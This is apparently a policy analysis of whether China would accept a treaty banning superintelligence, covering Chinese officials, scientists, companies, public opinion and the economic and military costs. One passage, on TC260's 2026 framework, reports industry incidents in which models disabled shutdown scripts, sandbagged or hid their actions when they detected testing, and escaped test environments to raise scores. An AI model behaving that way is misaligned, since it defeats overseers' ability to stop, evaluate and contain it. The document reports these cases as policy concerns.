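On 14 September 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's call for slower AI development, which Altman and Musk had backed. He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). CBS News appears to have translated the same complaint as "narratives of threat". Guo wanted all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI".

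TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that same day. The framework says that AI has begun to show self-accelerating progress, with models that learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is one of the main ways researchers think superintelligence could arrive quickly. The framework says people should be alert to whether the speed and direction of this progress will go beyond what humans can predict and control.

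The drafters also describe incidents reported by the industry. Some models that were told to shut down edited or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The drafters conclude that such behaviour raises new problems for people's ability to interrupt AI. They propose research into common norms for catastrophic risks, and in the same passage they name promoting innovation as the "first priority".

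Guo was softer in tone on 15 September, when reporters asked him about American researchers' warnings about AI. He said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) also reports that he cited the new framework as evidence of China's efforts.

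Guo's two answers conflict less than they seem to, because he was responding to different things. Monday's answer was about a proposal from American companies, and Chinese state newspapers were attacking that proposal as a scheme to preserve American dominance. When he was responding to the danger itself on Tuesday, he did not dismiss it. His first answer is good evidence that Beijing disliked that call for a slowdown, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a treaty that also bound American companies and gave China a veto, because nobody had offered one.

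### The Security Council and afterwards

The Security Council discussed AI again on 23 September. Representatives of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were due to speak along with Altman and Amodei, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. Fu Cong gave China's statement, which Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) summarises. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks, and for tough action against terrorists and criminals who misuse it. On military AI, he wanted countries to avoid an arms race and make sure humans always have the final say.

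He also defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports, and said that technology giants should submit to regulation by law. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that rapid progress was no reason to pause or to create new global structures. Fu did not ask for a pause either, but on paper China was asking for worldwide rules and the United States was refusing them.

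Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, was more cooperative on 23 October. He said that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well together, and should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In November another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, repeated the older complaint, urging countries not to form closed blocs or put up ideological barriers (UA.News, *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*). Days later, in Shenzhen, Xi again told Trump that AI must remain under human control.

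### What the officials support

The table sorts the main statements and one set of domestic rules by what they support. A dash means the quoted or reported words do not address the point.

| Speaker or body, occasion and date | Concern about control | Common rules | Ability to stop a system | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, ambassador, Security Council, July 2023 | "Runaway wild horse" | International warning and response mechanisms | "Stop button" | — |
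| Foreign Ministry, Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI risks in general | An international institution | — | — |
| Ding Xuexiang, vice premier, Davos, January 2025 | "Reckless competition" | "Robust rules" under the UN | — | — |
| Li Qiang, premier, Shanghai, July 2025 | — | A global framework, soon | — | — |
| Three Chinese agencies, guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | — | Developers should be able to block an agent | — |
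| Xi Jinping, president, Shanghai, July 2026 | "Forestall loss of control" | A consensus-based framework | Emergency response | — |
| TC260, Framework 3.0, 14 September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement, deception | Norms for catastrophic risks | Concern about models that refuse to shut down | Innovation is the "first priority" |
| Guo Jiakun, spokesman, 14 September 2026 | — | Global governance | — | "Open and inclusive development" |
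| Guo Jiakun, 15 September 2026 | "Getting out of control" | A global framework, led by the UN | — | — |
| Fu Cong, ambassador, Security Council, 23 September 2026 | AI's inherent and secondary risks | A global framework, led by the UN | Emergency response, human final say over military AI | — |
| Wang Yi, top diplomat, 23 October 2026 | Development under human control | "Globally-applicable rules" | — | — |
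| Mao Ning, spokesperson, November 2026 | — | Joint cooperation mechanisms | — | — |

Nobody in the table supports a limit on development, and the only two entries in the last column favour more of it. Even MIRI's memo, which gathers the favourable evidence, doesn't quote an official who wanted a limit. That is fairly strong evidence that no senior official has publicly supported one, though officials may speak differently in private. Zhang Jun did say in 2023 that it was necessary to "regulate the development of AI", but a government can regulate an industry closely while helping it grow as fast as possible.

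A ban on superintelligence is also narrower than a limit on AI in general. Beijing could reject a general slowdown and still agree never to build superintelligence, especially if it had no plans to. None of the officials quoted in the table mentions superintelligence, so they have neither accepted a ban on it nor ruled one out.

### Reasons other than fear

China would have reasons to make many of these statements even if its leaders were not very afraid.

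China's statements on AI safety are tied to its dispute with Washington over technology. Zhang, Xi and Fu each combined their remarks on safety with objections to American restrictions, which have cut China off from some of the world's most advanced technology, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). TC260 even lists export controls as a safety risk of AI, alongside deceptive models and poisoned training data, and accuses "certain countries" of cutting off supplies of chips and software. If Beijing brought that list to a negotiation, talks on AI safety would also cover chip sales. China also risks little by calling for global rules while the United States refuses to consider them.

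This explains the speeches at the UN better than it explains the technical work. A government interested only in appearances would have little need to tell its own software developers about models that disable shutdown scripts. But TC260 presumably wants foreigners to read its framework too, since it publishes a full English translation. Still, the committee was writing about AI that seeks power two years before the American companies called for a slowdown.

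The Party also worries about keeping control of society. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis of the third framework, finds that it covers the catastrophic risks debated in Washington but adds threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and algorithms that narrow what people see. It argues that Americans fear AI will escape human control, while China fears it will escape the order of state and society. Sheehan and Singer likewise noted the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content alongside the concern about loss of control. When Chinese officials say "human control", they may partly mean control by the authorities.

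The concern may still be sincere, because a party that tolerates no rival centre of power has good reason to fear an AI that might become one. But the party would probably try to keep such an AI under state supervision before it considered giving it up, and it would not welcome American inspectors in its data centres. According to OhmyNews, the framework's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Some of the fear is of other countries' AI. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Such a threat would give China a reason to strengthen its defences, and perhaps to catch up.

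In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also celebrated the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body that Wang Yi had opened to all in June, according to *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026). Fu told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. These appeals offer wider access to AI, and governments that China had courted with them might need persuading that AI should stop improving.

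MIRI's draft treaty would make that harder, because its two-member council is the sort of small club that Fu has condemned. Wang Yi's October remarks suggest that Beijing might avoid this problem if the two countries first discussed the rules and then presented them as rules for everyone.

Several of these motives are probably at work. Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the Reuters report. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The official record fits this description well. Chinese officials accept that people could lose control of AI, and they expect standards, monitoring and engineering to prevent it.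 MIRI's argument depends on their believing the much stronger claim that nobody who builds a superintelligence could control it, and there is no public sign that they do.

### Rules at home

Whether Beijing has made real sacrifices to reduce the danger is a better test than what it says, and it has done more than make speeches. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China has also started drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which Tse said would be the first in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet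 regulator, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

Other parts of the programme are less developed. The third framework is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick and that companies may follow it to win customers' trust. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, said China still lacked routine professional testing of AI safety guardrails. Companies may commission outside safety assessments, but Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside them, which Anthropic has advocated. In August a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader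 AI law, so the law is still some way off.

The existing rules do create extra work for developers and make products somewhat less convenient. For example, the framework's section on agents, as OhmyNews describes it, would have companies give every agent an identity, limit its permissions and obtain human approval for high-risk actions. But these measures govern what AI does in use, and none of them would cap or delay a training run. A government that only wanted reliable products and fewer cyberattacks would adopt most of them anyway.

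Chinese officials' actions match their words fairly closely. They talk about managing AI, not stopping it, and they have begun to manage it. No public measure requires China to give up a capability it could otherwise have had. But China's failure to pause is only weak evidence that its leaders are unafraid, since even a frightened government that was behind in the race might wait for the Americans to stop first. A clearer sign of fear would be the government holding back a leading Chinese model because its developers could not show that they could shut it down.

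## Chinese scientists, companies and public opinion

Chinese officials say AI must stay under human control, and they seem to think engineers can keep it there. Some of the scientists who advise them are much less confident, and two prominent ones have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. But the leadership also listens to technology companies, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced that his company was working towards superintelligence.

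### What the scientists fear

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, and leads the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In July 2024 he warned a Shanghai conference that people were creating a species far more powerful than themselves. If nobody acted, he said, "we are going to be eliminated", either by the machines or by people who misused them (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). MIRI's memo on China includes his prediction, made a year later, that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough.

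Yi Zeng, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher whom the memo quotes most often, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. At the end of April 2026, he said on a Capitol Hill panel chaired by Senator Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. This is close to MIRI's first premise, but a scientist who believes that no method exists yet may still hope to find one.

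Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, the State Council, spoke on the same panel. In 2024 he and Yao had co-written an article in *Science* warning of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". But in Washington, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), he proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could collaborate on safety technology, compatible standards and risk monitoring. The institute, which Xue heads, does not report him calling for a ban.

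These three are well connected, but they belong to a camp that Singer and colleagues describe as a minority in Chinese AI policy, where most discussion is about development and competitiveness.

### Red lines or a prohibition

In October 2023 Yao helped to start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, along with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. The first meeting asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). The meeting also recommended "clear red lines". If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to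 convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines.

This would be stricter than any public Chinese rule, because a regulator could stop a training run. But it wouldn't be a ban, because a developer who kept satisfying the regulator could still build superintelligence.

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went further in October 2025, when both signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The institute's newsletter also names Yao. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. So at least two senior Chinese scientists have publicly supported such a prohibition, and one of them has received a letter from Xi praising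 his scientific work. But the statement is a single sentence and leaves out the parts of MIRI's draft that Beijing would find hardest to accept, such as foreign inspectors and a register of chips. We can't infer from their signatures whether Yao and Zhang would support those.

Zeng's position is harder to classify. He signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments. On 9 January 2026 People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, printed an interview in which one of its commentators asked him why so many people had signed the superintelligence statement. Zeng explained their fears sympathetically but did not say whether he had signed. He said that the usual method of training AI on human feedback would probably fail for superintelligence, and that technologically advanced countries had a duty to prevent its reckless development while there were no rules. In an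 English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he concludes that "it is better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster.

The interview is some of the best evidence that Chinese scientists can discuss slowing down in official media. But Zeng asked for an effective international institution to coordinate AI governance, not for a treaty against superintelligence. His ideal was a superintelligence that developed empathy and altruism on its own, which suggests that he would accept one if scientists could make it good. And the commentator's example of recklessness was "some developed countries" that were pressing ahead at full speed.

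Even Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin ask for less when they negotiate with colleagues. In April 2026 they signed the declaration from the fifth International Dialogue, in London. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises it as a call for states to stop AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse from spreading. The signatories expected people with few technical skills to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and mentioned loss of control as one of the broader challenges. A joint declaration can only include what everyone will sign, so it may understate what the two men want, but it is probably a fair guide to what they think governments might accept.

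### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, several of these scientists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event beside the AI summit in Paris. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Zeng. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, publicly promotes it as China's equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. The idea of a national institute had gained support at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become it. The government avoided choosing between them by making the association a network of existing institutions.

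Fu says the association has government support, but it is not clear which department gave it. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it appeared to have no budget or staff of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association's website seemed to exist only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one.

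After dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in global talks on AI. They also thought the people behind it might be influencing Xi. Both could easily be true, since a government can set up a body for diplomatic reasons and then listen to its experts. But the evidence of influence is thin. It is mostly official language that resembles what the experts had been saying, and they had been advising the government for years before the association existed.

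The founders' programme does not call for a ban. A document from the Paris launch proposes scientific agreement on red lines and early warning thresholds for AI that might threaten human existence. It also says the international community should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". An international body with that power could block some models, but the document doesn't say who would decide which ones.

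### What the companies want

In August 2025, AI Frontiers observed that China's top laboratories, unlike America's, did not talk about building superintelligence. That changed on 24 September, when Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave a speech in Hangzhou titled "The Path Toward ASI". ChinaTalk (2025) called it the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company.

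In Geopolitechs' translation, *Alibaba CEO*, Wu described three stages of AI development. AI first learns from people. It then acts in the world with tools, which he said was the present stage. In the last stage, it learns directly from real-world data, builds its own training systems and improves its own design until it surpasses humans. Wu welcomed this recursive self-improvement as the moment when humanity would press the accelerator. A year later, the standards committee TC260 warned about it. To reach the last stage, Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, in AI infrastructure over three years. It expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

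Wu's company sells computing power, so a forecast of limitless demand is good for its business. He also seems to imagine superintelligence as a tool that multiplies what people can do, not as a weapon or a rival. He said he was optimistic about how humans would live with it, and described agents and robots working around the clock in every home and factory so that people could produce ten or even a hundred times as much. His speech is therefore weak evidence of a national race for military dominance, but stronger evidence that a ban would have a powerful opponent in China, since MIRI's draft would outlaw his third stage. Zhang Xinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost that Wu presented the path to superintelligence again that November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, so the first speech had evidently not got him into much trouble.

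Chinese developers have also made safety promises. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. Signatories promise to publish the levels of risk at which they would take protective action. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry then wrote a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. Alibaba evidently considered that promise compatible with Wu's plans.

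Some Chinese companies became more cautious in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* noted a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September, followed in October by a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on using Moonshot's model Kimi for offensive hacking. These steps affect how companies release and supervise their models but don't commit them to training less capable ones. They fall well short of the slowdown that Amodei and Altman called for that September.

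### What the public thinks

The most detailed survey on pausing AI covers students, not the general public. In April 2024 Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Some of their questions and results were:

| Question | Yes or agree | No or disagree | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large-scale AI? | 35% | 43% | 21% |
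| Could AI eventually threaten the human race? | 17% | 64% | 19% |
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% | 7% | 12% |
| Should the Chinese government regulate AI? | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| Will AI be developed safely without US–China cooperation? | 26% | 61% | 14% |

In a 2023 YouGov poll with a similar question, far more Americans supported a pause (58–61%, depending on the wording). Still, a third of China's most ambitious students accepted a worldwide pause even though few of them feared extinction.

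Corvino and Li also cite a Chinese poll by a research centre that Zeng runs, but they don't give the poll's sample size or date. In that poll, 27% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. When the centre asked whether safety and ethics rules should be compulsory for large models used in social services, 91% said yes. People in China seem much more willing to regulate AI than to stop it.

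Newer surveys have found continued optimism. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents said AI is more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The South China Morning Post reported a 2026 survey by University College London in which fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job. Neither result measures support for a ban on superintelligence.

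People in an authoritarian country may also give pollsters the answers they think the authorities want. The students had to provide their WeChat IDs to be paid, and their support for regulation, support for cooperation with the United States and reluctance to pause all matched government policy. One of the researchers said in the comments on *Survey* on the forum LessWrong that students had seemed relaxed and amused about taking part, but admitted that this was only an impression. *China's Last Bus* suggests that people who remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s may look optimistic when they are partly afraid.

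The gap between Chinese and American optimism is large and has appeared in several surveys since at least 2022, so it is probably real. The figures on a pause are less reliable, and the students answered before the AI incidents of 2026. Chinese leaders don't need to win elections. They face little pressure to seek a ban because public fear is low, but they could probably sign one without much public resistance.

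### How advice reaches the Politburo

Chinese academics often bring policy ideas to the leadership. University presidents are usually Party officials, and senior professors advise ministries and the State Council. In 2021 a science ministry advisory body chaired by Xue published ethical norms saying that AI should always be "under human control". Xi used the same phrase in Shanghai five years later, although there is no public record of how it reached him.

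The Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, also holds study sessions on subjects it considers important. In April 2025 it held its second on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated these proposals in his Shanghai speech. This is the main evidence for Singer and colleagues' suggestion that the safety experts had influenced him.

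Businesspeople also have access to China's leaders, and sometimes it is more direct. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the company's release of its R1 model in January 2025.

The experts' warnings have had less effect on the rules that companies must follow. In early 2024, a TC260 technical document told AI providers to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The national standard based on it, which the government issued in April 2025, omits that passage, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. The standard is officially voluntary, but companies have to show that they meet it when they register their products. TC260's 2026 framework again covers deception and self-improvement, this time at length, but it is only guidance.

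Singer and colleagues think a major accident could quickly turn Chinese leaders' attention from promoting AI to managing its risks, and that an accident at a Chinese laboratory would worry those leaders more than one abroad. If their attention did shift, Yao, who has already signed a call for a prohibition, could argue for one. Xue would more likely start with joint research and monitoring, and Xi would still listen to the companies.

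## What China would give up under a ban

Scientists who wanted China's leaders to prohibit superintelligence would have to persuade them that a ban was worth what China would give up. In the payoff example, any drawback of a ban meant that the danger had to be greater before a leader would prefer a ban to a race. Under MIRI's draft treaty, China could probably still use existing models to get most of what it officially wants from AI by 2030. Its larger losses would be in chips, future military power and the chance to build general AI.

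### Frozen models

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the draft's limit for new models. There seem to be no public estimates for the leading Chinese models of 2026, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. These models probably exceed the limit too, because Chinese developers have added computing capacity since R1.

Companies could keep offering all these models but could not improve them much, because further training of a model that predates the treaty could use at most 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek made R1 by training an earlier model, V3, to reason. By the MIRI team's rounded figures, that step took very roughly 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit. Smaller adjustments would be legal, though inspectors would have to approve any that used more than 10^22 FLOP. A hundred H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach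 the 10^23 limit in about a month. That much training might well be enough for a carmaker or a hospital group to adapt an existing model to its own work.

If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could have trained a new model as capable as R1 within the limit by about spring 2026. But the draft also restricts research into better algorithms, so new Chinese models would probably not be much better than R1, and China's best models would be the ones that existed when the treaty took effect.

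### The adoption targets

China's main plan for using AI is the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and for AI to spread through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The percentage targets are for how widely people use devices and agents, so a phone with a capable assistant would presumably count. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, summarising an Axios article, instead describes the 2030 target as AI in 90% of economic sectors. Existing models could run most of the products the plan covers, and cost and reliability would probably limit those products more than a lack of intelligence.

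The government has a similar policy for factories. It wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, alongside specialised models for every industrial sector, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the policy. China already has enough general-purpose models for this. MIRI's draft would permit specialised models of this kind, although any that needed a large training run would require an exemption.

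The five-year plan for 2026–2030, approved in March 2026, is harder to reconcile with a ban. Many of the uses it lists would survive, including crop breeding, power grid management and helping doctors in local clinics make diagnoses. But the plan (translated by EUCLERA as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*) also lists better model architectures, faster research into efficient training methods and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. MIRI's draft would restrict the research on architectures and training wherever it made general-purpose models more capable. China could build the clusters under monitoring, but could not use them to train larger models.

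The plan would make a ban easier for China in one respect. It calls for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) says the plan also centralises control over where companies build data centres. Beijing would therefore collect some of the information in the treaty's chip register anyway, but handing it to foreign inspectors would be painful.

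### Growth with fewer workers

China's population has fallen for four years in a row, according to Obozrevatel's summary. Beijing hopes robots can take over some of the work as people retire. In February, Xi visited a technology park outside Beijing and watched a pair of robotic hands thread a needle, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarised a New York Times report. The report also describes plans for digital versions of city specialists to treat patients in poor rural areas.

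Existing models and narrow AI could do much of this. MIRI's draft explicitly permits research on robots for specific tasks, so a robot that welds or sorts parcels would be allowed. A robot that could learn almost any job in a nursing home might not be, because it might need a general-purpose model, and the treaty's technical body could classify improving that model as restricted research.

The State Council's plan gives no estimate of how much AI will add to growth. There also seems to be no published estimate of how much Chinese growth depends on models better than today's, which is the growth a ban would prevent. To use a made-up figure for scale, if better models would have added half a percentage point to growth each year, China's economy would be about 5% smaller after ten years of a ban than without one. The five-year plan puts annual output at more than 140 trillion yuan, so at today's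 size the loss would be about 7 trillion yuan a year. After 30 years the economy would be about 14% smaller. If better models would have added only a tenth of a point each year, the loss after ten years would be about 1%.

A leader who expected general AI to replace most workers would estimate a far greater loss. But Obozrevatel reports that youth unemployment in China is about 19%, and AI that replaced junior office workers could make this worse. Under the AI Plus plan, officials are supposed to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. So a government that fears unrest would benefit somewhat from a pause in AI progress, at least while young people are struggling to find work.

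The economic cost would probably be small at first, because businesses need years to make good use of the models they already have, but it would grow the longer the ban lasted.

### The armed forces

China's five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, autonomous vehicles and networked information, according to the defence publisher Janes. China is already strong in some of this technology. The Chinese company DJI has more than 70% of the world drone market, according to Obozrevatel.

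MIRI's draft limits how developers train AI but barely addresses how armies use it. The People's Liberation Army could keep its existing models and use them for logistics, intelligence analysis and cyber operations. It could also build small systems to steer a drone or recognise a ship.

Larger military systems would be more difficult, because an American inspector would have to approve medium-sized training runs and could see the code. The largest runs would need an exemption, which Washington could veto. The draft allows lighter monitoring of chips at sensitive sites, but it has no similar provision for approving training runs. Chinese generals would probably find it intolerable to show Americans the code for a new weapon, and American generals would feel the same about Chinese inspectors. Negotiators would probably have to write a separate procedure for military training, which would also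 give each side an opportunity to cheat.

The army would also give up what a more general AI could do for it and narrow AI does poorly, such as planning a whole campaign or finding software flaws that today's models miss. How much this loss matters to Beijing depends mostly on whether it believes the United States has given up the same capabilities. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI in September as the main battleground of China's rivalry with America.

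### The chip industry

MIRI's draft conflicts most directly with Chinese policy on chips. Since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, Beijing has wanted a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. AI News (2026) reports that the five-year plan calls for high-performance AI chips and the software to support them. The State Council's plan also supports "breakthrough innovation" in AI chips.

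The draft's restrictions on chip design and manufacturing research would take effect while Huawei's chips still trailed Nvidia's. Members would also need the unanimous approval of the treaty's council to buy chip-making equipment from one another, which would give Washington a veto over machines that China badly wants. China would have the same veto over American purchases, but American companies can already get the best equipment.

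The damage could spread beyond AI. AI chips and phone processors are often made in the same factories with the same techniques, so a broad reading of the rule on manufacturing research would hold back much of China's electronics industry. Existing models and narrow AI would not make up for this loss.

In return, the draft's presumption in favour of chip sales between members might let Chinese companies buy better chips than they can make. But the draft doesn't require anyone to sell to them, and the United States could keep its export controls. Even if it lifted them, China would be relying on the supplier it has spent years trying to do without.

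### Open-weight models

Chinese companies have won customers and goodwill abroad by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Osaji argues that Beijing promotes models that are cheap, open and easy to export because it thinks having the most powerful model may not make a country the leading AI power. The government's manufacturing policy also aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

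A ban would leave much of this in place. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall models already released, so users in Brazil or Kenya could keep running Chinese ones. China's low prices might even become a bigger advantage, because American companies could no longer win customers back with much better models. But Chinese laboratories could no longer release stronger models or publish the methods behind them, and both practices have helped build their reputations.

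### Is China racing for general AI?

China would give up less under a ban if its leaders mainly wanted to spread AI through the economy rather than build superintelligence. Several observers think this is their main aim. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that Chinese officials are intent on wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer. The Wire China reports that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and that the top leaders have not made it a national target.

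In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings made the most detailed case that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were competing mainly on efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines. He supported this by comparing spending by US and Chinese companies. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, well above what Alibaba planned to invest over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

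The official plans largely support Chan's view. They set numerical targets and dates for adopting AI, but none for building general AI. But China's spending depends on what it can build as well as what it wants. Chan lists constraints on the industry among the reasons for its focus, and American export controls have made the best chips scarce. A company that can't buy enough chips to build the largest models will work on efficient ones instead. We can't tell from this whether Beijing would be content never to build general AI, or would start racing to build it as soon as it had the hardware.

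Some evidence from 2026 points towards racing. The five-year plan includes "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", though only in a single clause. It also includes "extraordinary measures" to help China lead the world in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of its stock market listing on developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Including Alibaba, which has plans for superintelligence, at least three major Chinese developers say they want to go well beyond applications.

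These are statements of ambition, however, and Zilan Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Her warning applies to both sides of this dispute, because a target of 90% adoption and a plan to build AGI are both ambitions.

The Chinese government probably cares more about AI adoption than about building AGI for now, although some leading Chinese companies want AGI and the government is keeping that option open. Beijing would therefore give up less under a ban in the next few years, but this does not necessarily make it more willing to sign. An adviser who thinks general AI is decades away would see little to lose from a ban on superintelligence, but also little reason to accept foreign inspectors and a freeze on chips to prevent it. If AI then improved enough to change the adviser's mind about the danger,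 it would probably also look more valuable.

### What compensation could cover

Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. A similar scheme could pay Chinese AI researchers whose work became illegal, and it would be cheap because the leading companies employ few of them.

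Other losses would be harder to make good:

| What China would lose | What could offset it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger general-purpose models | Access to the best existing foreign models | No further progress |
| Some economic growth | Chips for permitted uses, and better access to foreign markets | A loss that grows each year |
| An independent chip industry | Guaranteed supplies from abroad | Dependence on those suppliers |
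| Military uses of future AI | The same limits on the United States | Doubt about whether it was obeying them |
| The chance to lead the world in AI | Equal power on the treaty's council | The lost chance to overtake America |

Money would compensate China least for the last of these losses. Chinese officials have called the digital revolution that AI is driving "a major historical opportunity" for national rejuvenation (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025, *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*). National rejuvenation means restoring China's strength and wealth under Communist Party rule. This goal is central to how the Party justifies its power, so Xi could not easily trade that opportunity for market access.

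Even if other countries could offset some of China's losses, China would still be exposed. The United States could stop chip shipments within weeks if relations worsened, while China might need years to rebuild the chip research it had shut down. China would probably want a large domestic stock of chips before it closed any laboratories, but the draft limits stockpiling to prevent this.

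## Whether a ban would preserve the American lead

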